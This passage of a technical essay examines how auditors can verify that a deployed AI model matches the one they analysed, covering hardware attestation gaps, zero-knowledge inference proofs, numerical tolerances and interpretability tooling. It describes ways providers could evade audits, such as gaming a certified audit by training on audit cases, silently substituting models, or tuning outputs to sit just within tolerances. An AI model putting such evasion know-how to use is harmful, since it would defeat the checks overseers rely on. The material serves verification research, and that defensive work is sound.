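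The list of approved measurements is a weak point, because a measurement is useful only if someone has connected it to software that people have examined. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that all parties be able to audit the source code of the program in the TEE. They must then confirm that the running program came from that source, because whoever compiles it could add something. The best way is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the source gets an identical file and therefore an identical hash. Every stage has to be reproducible, including the compiler, the container and the final packaging. If that is not possible, auditors can analyse the compiled program directly, which is slower and less certain.

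Real services often fall short of this. *Is private inference real yet?*, a public registry that tests attested services every day, listed 22 endpoints from four companies in May 2026. Only one passed every automated check required of it. Some of the other 21 were unreachable and may not have been insecure, but several had specific gaps. RedPill's servers for one group of models ran a development version of the operating system, which let the operator log in with full control and change what was running. The attestation was genuine and accurately identified this software. A verification program from Phala, another company, read the verdicts of Intel's and NVIDIA's attestation services without checking their signatures, and the registry's own tests had the same flaw.

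The one endpoint that passed belonged to Venice, a company that resells access to models running on other companies' servers. *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* (Bednar, 2026) examined a Venice route in August 2026 and found that the attestation did not cover the serving software or the weights. A customer could therefore confirm that a real trusted execution environment (TEE) was handling the request, but not which model was running in it.

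Intermediaries are a further problem because a gateway may be attested while the server behind it is not. The gateway of NEAR AI, one of the four companies, did check the servers behind it, but it had no list of approved software, so any genuine and up-to-date Intel TEE would pass. On May 5, 2026, a customer's program that had requested DeepSeek-V3.1 through this service compared that name with the model name in the evidence and found that Qwen3.5-122B-A10B was running instead. Attestation exposed a real substitution, but only because the customer's software made a comparison that the gateway did not. A hash of the weights would have been stronger evidence than a name.

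An audit of one attested server does not show which weights are running on the provider's other, unattested servers. Each user's software has to require an attestation for its own connection and refuse to continue without one. If most customers use an interface that doesn't require attestation, the provider can serve them any model.

Hardware attestation depends on the company that made the chip, because anyone who obtained its signing keys could forge attestations for any model. Schnabl and colleagues' prototype requires trust in Amazon, which both supplies the TEE and operates the cloud. They suggest running the same audit on several makers' TEEs so that each party can rely on the one it trusts, but a flaw in any of those TEEs could then expose the weights. Google now lets customers of one of its TEE services use Intel Trust Authority to verify attestations, which separates the company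 that runs the machine from the one that checks it. This separation would be harder for a developer that serves its models on chips it designed itself.

NVIDIA's documentation and Cohere's *Security Model* both exclude at least some physical attacks on the hardware. This gap is significant when the provider under suspicion keeps the machines in its own building. Gloria Z thinks the biggest problem with using TEEs for AI governance is that the hardware itself is hard to audit. Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need to trust the hardware, because they rely on mathematics instead of a manufacturer's key, but they require far more computation.

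## The view that cryptographic proof should replace trust in hardware

A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. For a language model, the statement could be that the weights matching a published commitment produced a particular answer to a particular prompt. Like the hash in an attestation, the commitment fixes the weights without disclosing them. An auditor who knows the analysed model's commitment could check any served answer against it.

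Supporters prefer proofs to attestation because nobody has to trust the hardware or its maker. The proof concerns the calculation, so the same method works for GPUs, TPUs and chips the provider designed itself. Unlike attestation, a proof also guards against faulty kernels, because the provider cannot prove an answer that the specified calculation would not have produced. Anyone can check the proof later without the weights.

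Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) announced FlashProve, a prototype of such a system, and suggested uses ranging from consumer products to verifying that developers comply with limits on the pace of AI development.

### From weights to a proof

The provider first commits to the weights, for example by publishing the top hash of a Merkle tree. It then has to express the network as equations that a proof system can handle. These systems do arithmetic in a *finite field*, usually the integers modulo a prime $p$, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock.

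Additions and multiplications become equations directly. Other operations need extra values. To show that it divided 1,000 by 256 and rounded down to 3, the provider supplies the remainder, 232, and the equations are

$$1000 = 256\times 3 + 232, \qquad 0\le 232 < 256$$

For exponentials and similar functions, the provider shows that each pair of input and output appears in a fixed table.

Arithmetic modulo a prime $p$ wraps around when a total reaches $p$, which could let a cheater pass off a false sum as correct. For example, $3+6=2$ is valid modulo 7. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses a prime close to $2^{31}$, and a single step of a large model can add up 32,768 products of 8-bit integers, for a total as large as $2^{29}$. *Sable* therefore attaches limits to every equation so that no total can reach $p$ and wrap.

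Next the provider runs the model, commits to the intermediate values, and answers random challenges about whether they satisfy the equations. In most systems the provider derives the challenges from a hash of the commitments, so the proof is a file that an auditor can check without exchanging messages with the provider. To make the proof zero-knowledge, the provider also masks the values it reveals with random numbers.

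### Checking a product without computing it

Random challenges let a checker do much less work than the provider. The simplest example is a test for matrix multiplication that the Latvian mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published in the 1970s. Suppose a provider claims that $AB=C$, where

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&51\end{pmatrix}$$

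The last entry should be 50. After the provider has fixed $C$, the checker picks a random vector $r$, say $(1,1)$, and multiplies both sides by it:

$$A(Br)=A\begin{pmatrix}11\\15\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}41\\93\end{pmatrix},\qquad Cr=\begin{pmatrix}41\\94\end{pmatrix}$$

The results differ, so the claim is false. The vector $(1,0)$ would have missed the error because it ignores the second column. If the checker picks each entry of $r$ at random from 0 and 1, a wrong product passes at most half the time, and 20 independent tests reduce that to less than one in a million. If it picks them at random from the whole finite field, one test misses an error with probability at most $1/p$.

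Multiplying two $n$-by-$n$ matrices the ordinary way takes $n^3$ multiplications, while the test takes $3n^2$. The test saves nothing in the 2-by-2 example, where it takes 12 multiplications instead of 8, but for 4,096-by-4,096 matrices it takes about 50 million instead of 69 billion.

An outside checker doesn't have the weights, so it cannot run Freivalds' test directly. Many fast systems, including Sable, use a related method called *sumcheck*. Sumcheck combines both rows and columns at random until the claim about the whole product depends on one random combination of the numbers in each matrix. The provider then proves that those combinations match its commitments.

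### What proofs have cost

Early systems could handle only small models. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang cite a time of about an hour for a version of GPT-2 with 81 million parameters. Karvonen and colleagues report that in 2024, zkLLM took 986 seconds to commit to a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and 803 seconds to prove one forward pass. They also cite a 2025 system that took about 2,646 seconds per token for the 7-billion-parameter version.

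zkLLM should take about 13 minutes to prove an answer of 2,000 tokens. Karvonen and colleagues repeat an estimate of 18 days, plus 23 days for commitments, which treats the 803 seconds as the time needed to prove one token. Solberg's comparison of proving times implies that the 803 seconds covered about 2,048 tokens. As with replay, one pass over the finished text covers every position. The provider can also reuse the commitment to its weights. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM at 388 seconds for an entire inference on the 7-billion-parameter model. It proposes a check that takes milliseconds and opens only the values along sampled paths through the network, but the proof discloses the weights on those paths.

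Two systems from late 2026 are much faster. The FlashProve figures below come mainly from *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026).

| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion active per token |
| Length tested | 4,096 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Speed on one GPU | 92.5 seconds, or 44 tokens per second | About 110 tokens per second, in batches of 24 requests |
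| Size of proof | 135 MiB | 18.8 MB |
| Time to verify | 19 seconds on one CPU core | 17 seconds on 24 CPU threads, 21 on one |
| Hides the weights | No | Yes |

Sable's proof costs about 6.4 cents per request at public GPU prices and takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the same tokens through Sable's own serving software. FlashProve's overhead per GPU was about 72 times that of an ordinary vLLM deployment, and 94 times at the heaviest load. A company that proved every answer would therefore need dozens of GPUs generating proofs for each GPU serving users.

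Long texts take more computation because the work of attention grows with the square of the length. At 16,384 tokens, attention makes up about half of Sable's computation. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for proving training, the softmax step in attention took 56–64% of the proving time even at 512 tokens.

Neither system is ready for a commercial service. Sable isn't zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights, so Sable suits only open models. By default, FlashProve checks a single token per proof, the one to which the model assigns the highest probability given the preceding text. An optional policy checks every token in a reply, but against a looser standard. It doesn't check random sampling, and a provider could cut a reply short and still prove the shorter version. Sable covers every token, the sampling and the stopping rule. Only a proof that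 covers sampling could have exposed the fault in Anthropic's approximate top-k in 2025.

Proofs also move trust from the chip maker to the mathematics and the verification software. Anthropic's team used Lean to prove FlashProve's protocol sound and to write a slow reference verifier, which agreed with the fast C++ verifier on every test proof. However, Pogorelec reports that the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match, so people still have to compare them by hand.

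### Integers in the proof, floating point in service

Cryptographic proofs use exact equations in a finite field, but commercial models use floating point, so most proof systems replace the model with an integer version. FlashProve's version gave a different most probable token from the 16-bit model at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions in two sets of text. For Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B, the figure was 13.7%. Benchmark scores changed less. Sable's versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.6 points of the originals on MMLU and within 1.7 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

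Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider the gap acceptable for inference, although not for training. It is not acceptable for an audit of the 16-bit model, because Sable's proof does not cover the original weights. A provider can close the gap by serving the integer version and having the auditor study that same version. Solberg wrote serving software for this purpose. With 32 simultaneous requests, it generated text at 79% of the speed of an ordinary 8-bit version, but took 2.7 times as long to process the prompts.

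If the provider keeps serving in floating point, an honest answer may contain tokens that the integer model would not have chosen, so the provider can't prove that answer. Song (2026) notes in *FlashProve-Next* that these failures also leak information, because they depend on hidden activations. Song's system instead records the real floating-point calculation, commits to it, and proves that randomly chosen pieces are correct within a rounding limit for each operation. The commitment also covers hidden system prompts, which an auditor would otherwise have to check separately.

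The price is a large allowance for cheating. By default, a provider could skip just under half of the calculation, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every answer and still pass. A provider that exceeds one of these limits passes 105 random checks with probability at most

$$(1-0.5)^{105}=2^{-105}$$

The probability has to be this small because the hash supplies the challenges, so a cheat can change a random value and try again. Song allows for $2^{64}$ attempts. The default uses three groups of 105 checks. Lowering the limit from 50% to 10% requires 2,073 checks in all, and the proof then takes about 6.6 times as much work.

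Song is mainly concerned with providers who cut costs, and the design explicitly does not protect against small changes to the text. This makes the design less useful for safety audits, because changing a few tokens at the start of an answer could turn a refusal into compliance. The prototype is also at an early stage. One reported proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time, and Song has not yet proved that this faster version is zero-knowledge.

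Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose proving the chip's 16-bit arithmetic directly, using equations that reproduce its rounding. Their design is for training, and they estimated in June 2026 that a deployable proof of concept would take about three years.

### Proving that a model passed an audit

A provider can also prove the result of an evaluation. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes a four-step procedure. The provider converts the model into equations, the parties choose a dataset, and the provider proves the model's output for each item. Later, a user can challenge the provider to prove that a particular answer to an input came from weights with the same hash as those in the evaluation. South and colleagues tested it on small models, including a miniature language model.

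The "predict, then prove" strategy gives users the answer immediately and the proof seconds or minutes later. This makes long proving times tolerable when the purpose is to keep a record for auditors.

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) extends cryptographic proof to training. In its protocol, ZkAudit, the provider commits to the training data and the weights, and proves that training on that data produced those weights. The provider can then compute any audit function an outsider requests and prove that the result is correct. For example, a copyright holder could find out whether the training data included their work without seeing the data. The protocol does not hide the model's architecture.

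These proofs show that a particular model had a property on particular data. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows how a provider can exploit that. For example, an insurance company that wants to deny claims might first have to pass an accuracy audit. If it knows the audit cases, it can include each one in its training data with the correct decision and add slightly altered copies labelled "deny". A model trained on this data gets the audit cases right and denies almost everything else. The company can truthfully prove that it followed the training procedure, that the model passed the audit, and that the same model now serves customers.

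In one experiment, a model scored over 99% on the audit data and under 30% on new cases from the same population. Adding extra copies of the audit cases to the forged training data allowed it to pass a standard statistical test for differences between the two datasets. The attack also worked when the provider knew only some of the audit cases. Most of the experiments used decision trees, which are much simpler than language models, and the tests on neural networks were only preliminary.

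Luck and colleagues examined nine published protocols and found six at least partly vulnerable. Three of those six lacked the detail needed for a definite verdict, but they would use public datasets, which a provider could study in advance. The cryptography in these protocols is sound, but their definitions of security don't cover how a model behaves on data outside the audit.

### Commit, then sample, then prove

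Under the stronger definition, a model that passes must have the property, within a small margin, on the whole distribution of cases. Luck and colleagues meet this requirement by having the provider commit to the model before the auditor draws $n$ fresh cases at random. The provider then proves the result on those cases. Because the provider can't change the model after seeing the cases, it can't tailor the model to them.

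For accuracy, let $t$ be the highest acceptable error rate and $\delta$ a margin. The auditor passes the model if its measured error is at most $t+\delta$. The chance of failing a model whose true error is at most $t$, or of passing one whose true error exceeds $t+2\delta$, is no more than

$$2e^{-2n\delta^2}$$

With $t=5\%$ and $\delta=2\%$, a model passes if it errs on at most 7% of the sample, and the auditor can then be confident that its true error is at most 9%. The auditor needs 10,000 fresh cases to keep the chance of each kind of mistake below one in 1,000. Halving the margin to 1% raises that to 40,000.

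At FlashProve's speed, one H100 could prove 10,000 runs of 1,024 tokens in about 26 hours, not counting the proof of the scoring. That is affordable, but writing and labelling the fresh cases may cost more. The provider also sees these cases during the audit, and Luck and colleagues think a test set is unlikely to be secure once the provider has learned much of it, so the next version of the model would need new cases.

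Detecting rare dangers takes an even larger sample. An auditor needs about 69,000 sampled answers, none of them dangerous, to be 99.9% confident that the true rate of dangerous answers is below one in 10,000. For a safety audit, the distribution also has to include requests from people trying to misuse the model.

### Answers without proofs and questions nobody asked

Each proof covers only one answer. At a 72-fold overhead, proving one answer in 1,000 would add about 7% to a provider's computing needs, so proving randomly chosen answers is much more practical than proving all of them. As with replay, the provider must not be able to predict which answers will be challenged or substitute different records afterwards. Users whose software never requests a proof have no protection, which is also true of attestation.

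The auditor must also know that the commitment belongs to the model they analysed. With Sable, anyone who has an open model's weights can recompute the commitment. A commitment that hides the weights includes secret random values, so the provider would have to open it for the auditor or prove the match some other way.

Secrecy can also keep outsiders from noticing what an audit missed. South and colleagues give the example of a facial recognition system that works much better on white and male faces, a difference that its overall accuracy doesn't show. Outsiders can discover the difference if the provider publishes the system's proven output for every image, but competitors can then use those outputs to train a copy. If the provider publishes only the proven overall score, outsiders can't look for disparities the audit didn't measure.

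## How much numerical difference an auditor should accept

Replay, differential testing and spot checks inside a TEE all need a tolerance. A tolerance that is too tight will lead the auditor to accuse honest providers whose chips add numbers in a different order, while one that is too loose will let a provider compress the weights and still pass. Some tools use a round number, such as the checker that Zhan and colleagues built, which by default counts two values as matching when they agree to within 0.01. Whether that is strict or lax depends on the number format, the operation and the input.

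### The rounding error in a long sum

Yao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *TAO*, start from a standard result about the largest error that rounding can cause. When a chip adds $x$ and $y$, it returns $(x+y)(1+\delta)$, where the size of $\delta$ is at most $u$. This limit, the *unit roundoff*, depends on the number format. If the chip adds three numbers in order, it gets

$$\hat s=\big((x_1+x_2)(1+\delta_1)+x_3\big)(1+\delta_2)$$

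The first number has picked up both rounding factors and the third only one. In a sum of $n$ terms, no term picks up more than $n-1$ factors. Each entry in a matrix product is a sum of $n$ products, and rounding each product adds one more factor, so the most that any term can collect is $n$. Its relative error is then at most

$$\left|\prod_{j=1}^{n}(1+\delta_j)-1\right|\le(1+u)^n-1\le e^{nu}-1\le\frac{nu}{1-nu}$$

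The last step holds only if $nu$ is less than 1. Adding the errors of all the terms gives a bound on the whole sum:

$$|\hat s-s|\le\frac{nu}{1-nu}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|x_i|$$

For a sum of 4,096 terms, the format makes an enormous difference:

| Format | Unit roundoff $u$ | $nu$ | $\sqrt{n}\,u$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | $2^{-24}$ | 0.00024 | 0.000004 |
| 16-bit (fp16) | $2^{-11}$ | 2 | 0.03 |
| bfloat16 | $2^{-8}$ | 16 | 0.25 |

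In 32-bit arithmetic, rounding can change the result by at most about 0.02% of the terms' combined size. In bfloat16, $nu$ is 16, so the bound does not apply and an auditor cannot use it to rule out an error of any size.

The combined size of the terms can also be much larger than their sum, because positive and negative terms cancel. If the sizes of the terms add up to 1,000 but the sum is 1, the 32-bit bound allows an error of 0.24, about a quarter of the sum. A limit stated as a percentage of the sum will therefore be too tight for some honestly computed sums.

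The worst case requires every rounding error to be as large as possible and to have the same sign. If the errors are independent and average zero, they mostly cancel, and the total error grows with $\sqrt{n}$ instead of $n$. Yao and colleagues use a bound of roughly $4\sqrt{n}\,u$ times the combined size of the terms, which holds with at least 99.93% probability. For 4,096 terms in 32 bits, this bound is 16 times tighter than the worst case. In bfloat16, it still allows an error about as large as the combined size of the terms.

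Errors are not always random, however. Shi (2026), in *Beyond atol and rtol*, gives the example of multiplying 4,096 ones by a number slightly above 1.0058 and adding up the results. Bfloat16 cannot represent that number exactly, so the chip rounds it up to about 1.0078. The same small error then enters the sum 4,096 times, and the total is 4,128 instead of 4,120. A bound that assumes independent errors allows a difference of only 1.42, so an auditor who relied on it would flag this correct calculation every time.

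Most kernels avoid the problem of adding in bfloat16 by storing numbers in 16 bits but adding them up in 32. Even then, tensor cores may cut off the extra digits instead of rounding to the nearest value. Shi found that this biased matrix products towards zero on both GPUs tested, so these errors do not cancel either.

### Fixed tolerances in kernel tests

Engineers who test kernels usually choose two numbers, an absolute tolerance $a$ and a relative tolerance $b$. An output $o$ passes if it is close enough to the reference value $r$:

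$$|o-r|\le a+b\,|r|$$

One vLLM test set both tolerances to 0.5, so if the correct answer was 1, anything from 0 to 2 would pass. A wrong memory offset was corrupting some outputs of the kernels under test. When the developers fixed it, they tightened the tolerances to between 0.005 and 0.01. The test was also weak because it covered only a small part of the output, and a second fault in the same code survived until a later release.

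Tight tolerances also cause problems, because they can flag correct results. PyTorch's default tolerances flagged 24% of the correct runs that Shi tested from Liger-Kernel, a library of GPU kernels. Often the error was in the reference used for comparison. In one case, the kernel's answer was almost exactly right, but the 16-bit PyTorch reference was off by 24%.

No single tolerance worked for all inputs. For one normalization kernel, correct implementations needed a tolerance of 0.00625 on ordinary random inputs but 0.125 on inputs close to zero, 20 times as much. A tolerance wide enough for inputs close to zero will miss many faults on ordinary ones. Shi's program instead calculates an acceptable range for each output from the input and the places where the kernel rounds. On one GPU it detected 116 of 124 deliberately faulty kernels, compared with 59 to 83 for four fixed tolerances, and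 it raised no false alarms in the main tests. However, it only checks individual kernels, and the auditor has to know where each one rounds.

Any tolerance that accepts every legitimate result will also let some faults pass, because a faulty kernel can produce a result that a correct kernel could have produced. For example, normalization kernels add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. A kernel that adds it in the wrong place changes ordinary outputs by about one part in a million, which is too small to distinguish from rounding error. When the inputs are close to zero, the same mistake changes the outputs by orders of magnitude. The auditor needs inputs close to zero to catch this fault, since a tighter tolerance would only produce false alarms.

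Chen (2026), in *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels*, tested this limit on kernels that multiply 8-bit integers. Adding integers is exact, so two correct kernels can differ only at the end, when they scale the total and round it to bfloat16. Chen planted five kinds of rounding fault there, using data from all 196 linear layers of Qwen3-1.7B. The tolerance was one bfloat16 step, the smallest that allows correct kernels to differ. The test never detected four of the five faults, because each moved a result by at most one step. By contrast, giving the two kernels different inputs often moved results by tens to thousands of steps.

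Chen removed the need for a tolerance by making every scale a power of two. Scaling is then exact apart from the final rounding, and correct kernels have to agree in every bit. vLLM's two kernels agreed on all 196 layers, up from eight. A fault that cut off digits instead of rounding was then detected whenever it changed an output. Accuracy changed little at the three model sizes tested, with perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) changing by −0.28% to +0.48%. However, the provider has to quantize the model again to get these scales, so an auditor would need to study the new version.

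### TAO and thresholds measured on real chips

TAO stands for Tolerance-Aware Optimistic verification, where "optimistic" means that an answer stands unless someone challenges it in time. TAO and Verde both narrow a dispute down to one operation in the computation graph, but only Verde needs honest machines to produce results that match bit for bit.

Yao and colleagues calculate a theoretical error bound for each operation separately. Carrying worst-case errors through a whole network would make the bounds too loose to use. They also measure how much each operation's results really vary. For each model, they ran 50 inputs on four types of NVIDIA GPU (RTX 4090, RTX 6000, A100 and H100) and compared every pair of GPUs. An operation's output contains many numbers, so they recorded percentiles of the differences, such as the median and the maximum. The threshold for operation $i$ at percentile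 $p$ is three times the largest value found for any input $s$ and any pair of GPUs $j$ and $k$:

$$\tau_i(p)=3\,\max_{j,k,s}\ \mathrm{Percentile}_p\big(|y_i^{(j,s)}-y_i^{(k,s)}|\big)$$

Thresholds for relative differences are set in the same way. Using percentiles makes it harder to hide a widespread change. Suppose an honest provider's results typically differ by 1 millionth and occasionally by 100 millionths. A provider that shifted every number by 50 millionths would stay within the limit on the maximum but far exceed the limit on the median.

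The model's owner publishes cryptographic commitments to the weights, the graph and these thresholds. The provider then runs the model and commits to its input and output. A challenger who recomputes the answer and finds too large a difference can open a dispute. The provider splits the graph into consecutive pieces and commits to the values entering and leaving each piece. The challenger recomputes the pieces and picks the first one whose output differs by more than its thresholds allow, which the provider then splits again. When the provider split into two pieces each time, 11 to 13 rounds were enough for the four models tested, whose graphs had 1,000 to 5,000 operations. The challenger's total computation was between 0.39 and 1.24 times that of running the model once.

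At the end, both sides agree on the inputs to a single operation. If the provider's output is outside the theoretical bound, the provider loses. Otherwise a committee reruns the operation and votes on whether the output is within the measured thresholds. This last step requires most of the committee to be honest.

For the two language models tested, BERT-large and Qwen3-8B, the measured thresholds were 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the theoretical bounds. For ResNet-152, an image classifier, the two were much closer. Yao and colleagues then tested whether a provider that knew the limits could change a model's prediction while staying within them. They grouped the attempts by how unlikely the new prediction was. These are the success rates for the most successful group:

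| Model | Measured thresholds | Theoretical bound, random errors | Theoretical bound, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 0% | 0% | 58.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 2.4% | 12.6% |

TAO uses the random-error version of the theoretical bound, so the 2.4% figure applies to it. That is still too high for a safety audit, because a dishonest provider could work out in advance which answers it could change, and change only those. Every attempt failed against the measured thresholds, even when Yao and colleagues loosened them threefold. With the thresholds at their normal setting, the attempts on Qwen3-8B moved the model only about 4% of the way to a different token.

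The measured thresholds also raised no false alarms in tests on 1,000 honest inputs. The true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, which would mean about 3,000 disputes a day for a service that had a million requests checked daily. The experiments used 32-bit arithmetic. Most commercial services use 16 bits or fewer, so honest results would differ more and the thresholds would have to be looser.

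### Which machines count as honest

Thresholds based on measurement depend on which machines the auditor measures. Karvonen and colleagues used Token-DiFR, which scores how far each of the provider's tokens was from being the auditor's own choice. To allow for ordinary variety in hardware, they pooled honest runs on A100 and H200 GPUs, with the model on one chip or split over four. Pooling made almost no difference for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B.

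For the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B, pooling hid the two smallest faults, the temperature of 1.1 and the sampler fault that affected 1% of tokens. With false alarms limited to 1%, the standard score could not detect the temperature change better than chance, even with 10,000 tokens. The raw scores show why:

| Qwen3-30B-A3B server | Average score | Score exceeded by one token in 1,000 |
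|---|---|---|
| Honest, same setup as the auditor | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Honest, one A100 | 0.02 | 4.02 |
| Honest, Transformers software | 0.06 | 5.24 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| 8-bit cache | 0.02 | 1.80 |
| 4-bit weights | 0.05 | 3.07 |

The server with the wrong temperature produced results closer to the auditor's than the correctly configured A100 did, so any threshold loose enough to accept the A100 would also accept the wrong temperature. Cross-entropy, a simpler measure of how unlikely the tokens are, detected both faults, because a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common. The auditor's choice of statistic can therefore matter as much as the threshold.

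Karvonen and colleagues judged that the honest run with Hugging Face's Transformers library differed from the reference about as much as a server with an 8-bit cache did. They considered that too large to count as normal variation, so they left the run out of the main baseline and reported it separately. Its average score was closer to that of the 4-bit weights. The scores leave out tokens that the auditor's top-k or top-p filter would have removed, which were most common with the 4-bit weights. On the other two models, Transformers was as close to the reference as the other honest setups were.

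Excluding the run was reasonable, since including it would have made quantization look normal. But many researchers use Transformers for interpretability. If they studied Qwen3-30B-A3B with it, the model they analysed would fall outside the baseline, even if every production server passed.

Karvonen and colleagues also suggest a simpler method for everyday use: the auditor picks one reference and tolerates as much difference as an 8-bit cache or a temperature of 1.1 would cause. This avoids testing every type of machine, but it would also accept both of those changes, which the researchers treat as faults in their own experiments. They say that users must decide which differences are acceptable, and their data support this, because no measurement could have settled whether the Transformers run belonged in the baseline.

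### Three rules for setting the tolerance

An auditor could accept only as much difference as the provider's hardware produces when running the analysed model unaltered. The auditor then doesn't have to decide which differences matter, and any difference beyond the limit has a cause that someone can look for. The rule is also sensitive enough to detect quantization that users would never notice. But the limit depends on the provider's equipment. A company with many kinds of chip gets a looser limit than a company with one kind, and adding a noisy old GPU to the baseline makes cheating easier. A provider can also fail the test because of a difference that affects nobody.

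Auditors could also base the tolerance on outputs, since users mostly care about a model's answers. Moonshot AI sets pass marks for companies serving Kimi K2 based on when the model calls tools, not on the numbers inside it. This approach lets providers compress a model if its answers stay as good. The 8-bit copy of Llama 3 70B scored within half a point of the original on MMLU, so it would pass any sensible limit on that benchmark.

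But a benchmark average can hide a change in rare behaviour, and two models can get the same score by answering different questions correctly. This rule is also hard to turn into a limit on logits, because a tiny difference can decide between two nearly tied tokens. Yao and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance on a tie-break, such as always choosing the near-tied token that comes first in a fixed order. That would stop honest servers from diverging at those points, although the provider would have to change its sampler.

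The tolerance could instead depend on whether the difference might change the audit's conclusion. Suppose an audit found that a share $a$ of answers were dangerous, and the highest acceptable share is $L$. If the served model's answers would get a different verdict in at most a share $d$ of cases, its dangerous share is at most $a+d$, even if every change is for the worse. The conclusion therefore survives if

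$$d\le L-a$$

With $a=0.2\%$ and $L=1\%$, the auditor can accept changed verdicts in up to 0.8% of cases. If the two systems got the same verdict on all of 373 random prompts, the auditor could be 95% confident that the rate of changed verdicts is within that limit, ignoring sampling error in $a$. With $L=0.25\%$, the auditor would need about 6,000 prompts.

This rule addresses the question an audit is meant to answer, and it shows why one tolerance cannot suit every audit. It also takes the most work, because the auditor has to compare the two systems again for each conclusion, on prompts like those in the original audit. A result about refusals would not carry over to medical advice. If the conclusion concerns the network's internal workings, comparing verdicts on its answers is not enough, and the auditor needs a limit on the internal quantity the study measured.

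The hardware rule and the conclusion rule work well together. A difference larger than hardware noise is a good trigger for an investigation, because this threshold is sensitive and an auditor can measure it in advance. Exceeding it is a weak reason to throw out an audit, though, since an 8-bit cache may do so without affecting anything the audit measured. Once an investigation has found the cause, the auditor can check whether the audit's conclusion still holds. The output rule is most useful to customers who want to know whether a cheaper service is good enough.

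### Setting the rule before seeing the results

Every step in these methods requires the auditor to choose between defensible options, such as which machines to treat as honest, which statistic to use, and whether to multiply the threshold by two or three. Karvonen and colleagues found that the right limit on extreme scores could reduce the number of tokens needed by more than a factor of five. An auditor who makes these choices after seeing a provider's score can pass or fail almost any borderline case, perhaps without meaning to.

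In kernel testing, the pressure is usually to loosen tolerances. Shi searched the histories of 11 open-source kernel libraries and estimated that developers had loosened test tolerances about 2.5 times as often as they had tightened them. Some of those changes were surely justified, since a test that keeps rejecting correct kernels is useless, but loosening the tolerance is the easiest way to make a failing test pass.

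Running several tests creates a similar problem. Karvonen and colleagues recommend using several statistics because each is good at detecting different faults. If an auditor uses five, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, an honest provider's chance of failing at least one can be almost 5%. The rule therefore has to state in advance how the auditor will combine the results, including how many failed tests count as an overall failure.

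Chen's study is a good example of how to do this. Before collecting any data, Chen wrote down the thresholds and 63 predictions about which checks would detect which faults. A trial on two layers then contradicted three predictions, and Chen changed them before the full run. All three changes favoured the test suite, and together they turned 1,278 of 8,232 results from errors into successes. Because the original predictions were on record, Chen could report both versions. The suite made no errors against the revised predictions, but under the original ones one check missed 25% of the faults it should have caught and another gave false alarms 56% of the time. Chen had also promised in writing to withdraw an earlier claim, that the suite could show whether two kernels were interchangeable, if the results went against it, and withdrew it when they did.

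The main argument against announcing a tolerance is that a dishonest provider can aim to stay just below it. This matters more when the tolerance is wide. In Yao and colleagues' tests, simulated cheating that took the limits into account still failed every time against the measured thresholds, but not every time against the theoretical bounds. An auditor can also publish the rule but keep secret which requests it will check.

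A fixed rule still has to allow for new equipment. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a new GPU or software library may cause an honest provider's results to exceed the old thresholds, and they would settle the resulting disputes, then update the thresholds. If the update relies on the disputed results, a provider could loosen its own limit by deploying a noisy setup and calling it an upgrade. It would be safer for the auditor to run the audited weights on the new equipment and set the new thresholds before it handles any users' requests.

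## Whether interpretability findings carry over to the served model

An interpretability researcher might report that a pattern appears in a model's activations whenever the model recognises that it is being tested. Matching outputs can't confirm that the served model has this pattern, because another network could give the same answers without it. But the served model is usually the same network with its numbers rounded differently, so the dispute is about whether findings still hold after that rounding.

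### What research software changes

TransformerLens, a popular interpretability library, was built on re-implementations of each network that let researchers read and alter the values inside. Dumas (2025) warns that such re-implementations introduce numerical mismatches with the original. Dumas's own library, *nnterp*, avoids the mismatch by working on the Hugging Face Transformers code directly, but changes in that code can then break researchers' experiments. In version 4.54, Llama and Qwen layers began to return a plain array of activations instead of a tuple (a group of several items). Code that took the first item of the tuple now got the activations for the first text in the batch, so many experiments silently went wrong. *nnterp* caught the change on the first day because it tests every model on loading, checking, for example, that arrays have the expected shape and that altering an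 activation alters the output.

Attention weights, which set how much each token draws on earlier ones, are a special case because fast kernels such as FlashAttention compute them in pieces and never store the full table. To read the weights, researchers have to switch to a slower implementation that stores them. A finding about attention weights may therefore concern a table that the served model never stores in full.

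Some research software also rewrites the weights to make them easier to interpret. TransformerLens, for example, can *fold* the learned weights of a normalization step into the matrix that comes next. Suppose the normalized activations are $(1,-1)$, the normalization weights are $(2,\,0.5)$, and the next layer's weights are $(3,4)$. The original and folded versions compute

$$(2,\,-0.5)\cdot(3,4)=6-2=4,\qquad (1,-1)\cdot(6,2)=6-2=4$$

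Both versions give the same result, but the activations entering the layer are $(2,-0.5)$ in one and $(1,-1)$ in the other. A detector that adds the two activations would read 1.5 in the first version and 0 in the second. Two programs can therefore compute the same function and still give different readings at the point a study examined.

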